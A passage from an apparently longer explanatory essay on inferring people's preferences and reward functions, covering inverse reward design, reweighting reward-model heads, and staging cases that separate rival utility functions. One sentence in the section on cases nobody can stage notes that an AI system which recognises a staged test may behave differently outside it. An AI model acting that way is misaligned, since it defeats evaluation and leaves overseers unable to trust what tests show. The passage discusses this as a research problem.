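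In one example, the analyst estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of driving along a road to another. Six pieces of feedback are consistent with any strength of preference from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary estimate that fits the feedback could be wrong by about 1.64. The true value was 0.39, fairly close to the midpoint, but because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the analyst can't be sure which way of driving the person prefers.

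An earlier method treated hand-written reward functions with caution. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She doesn't think of lava because the training environment has none. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through lava the first time it encounters it.

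The method treats the designer's reward function only as evidence about what she wants in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the assumption that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour there. Many possible true rewards are consistent with this, and they give lava very different values, so the robot plans cautiously and avoids the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward or avoiding states whose possible rewards vary widely.

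The same caution would make the robot avoid a new kind of ground even if it was harmless or useful. A friend who used this method to choose the canteen woman's lunch would never bring her dumplings, even if she liked them a lot. To find out whether the caution is necessary, someone has to ask her whether she likes dumplings.

### Training models to disagree

To find a distinguishing case, the analyst first needs rival functions that disagree, but training a neural network normally produces only one function. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a two-stage method. It first learns several functions that fit the training data but differ on unlabelled examples from the new situation, then uses a few labels from that situation to choose between them.

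In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) apply a related idea to reward models. They attach 100 small scoring networks, called heads, to one language model and train them on the same set of comparisons between answers. Each head includes a fixed random component, which helps keep the heads different. To adapt the reward model to a new user or task, the program gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few new comparisons. Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37, and the program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The program can also choose new comparisons on which the heads disagree most.

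On a standard set of tests, the original reward model had an accuracy of 88.4%, and a simple average of the heads scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads with one new comparison for each kind of task lowered accuracy to 86.5%, but five comparisons raised it to 88.5% and ten to 89.7%. The best possible weights, which the researchers could find only by using the test answers, gave 93.1%. Some combinations of the heads were therefore much better than any that ten comparisons per kind of task could identify.

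Reweighting didn't help on four other datasets, including one of wildlife photographs and one of satellite images. Lee and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had learned what the new data required. Reweighting was more successful when people disagreed about which answers were better, because different heads could represent different people's preferences.

### Cases nobody can stage, and rivals that are all wrong

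Some choices that would distinguish rival utility functions are too expensive or dangerous to set up. San Francisco couldn't observe how many people would walk to BART stations until it had built them. An analyst can ask someone what she would do with a gamble for $10 million, but she may choose differently if the money is real. An AI system that recognises a staged test may also behave differently outside it.

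Even when developers can stage a case, they need to know what the right behavior is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training reward is correct in levels that distinguish rival goals, and warn that it may not be. A designer who never thought about cheese outside the corner may have written a reward that is wrong for those levels. Minimax regret training would then find them and train the agent to do the wrong thing in them.

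The rival functions may also all be wrong. Suppose the woman takes $300 over the fifty-fifty chance of $1,000, which counts against the power function, and then takes a fifty-fifty chance of $10,000 over $200, which counts against the exponential one. If she made no mistakes, the analyst has to discard both and look for another kind of function. A method that only adjusts the functions' relative weights could miss this, because the weights add up to 1 however badly all the functions predict. So he should also check how often the best remaining function predicts her choices correctly.

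This check doesn't catch every shared error. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic behavioural model will be completely accurate, so an analyst who compares many reward functions under one model may be comparing only wrong explanations. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold with an imperfect expert, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. That error is small only if the expert is close to optimal in the environments used.

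For example, the analyst inferred K by watching the taxi driver after the trains became less frequent. He assumed that she knew how the change had affected the queue. If she hadn't noticed, she would keep going to the station 62% of the time, and he would conclude that she didn't care about the queue. Observing her for more days would make him more confident in this conclusion until she learned that the queue had changed.
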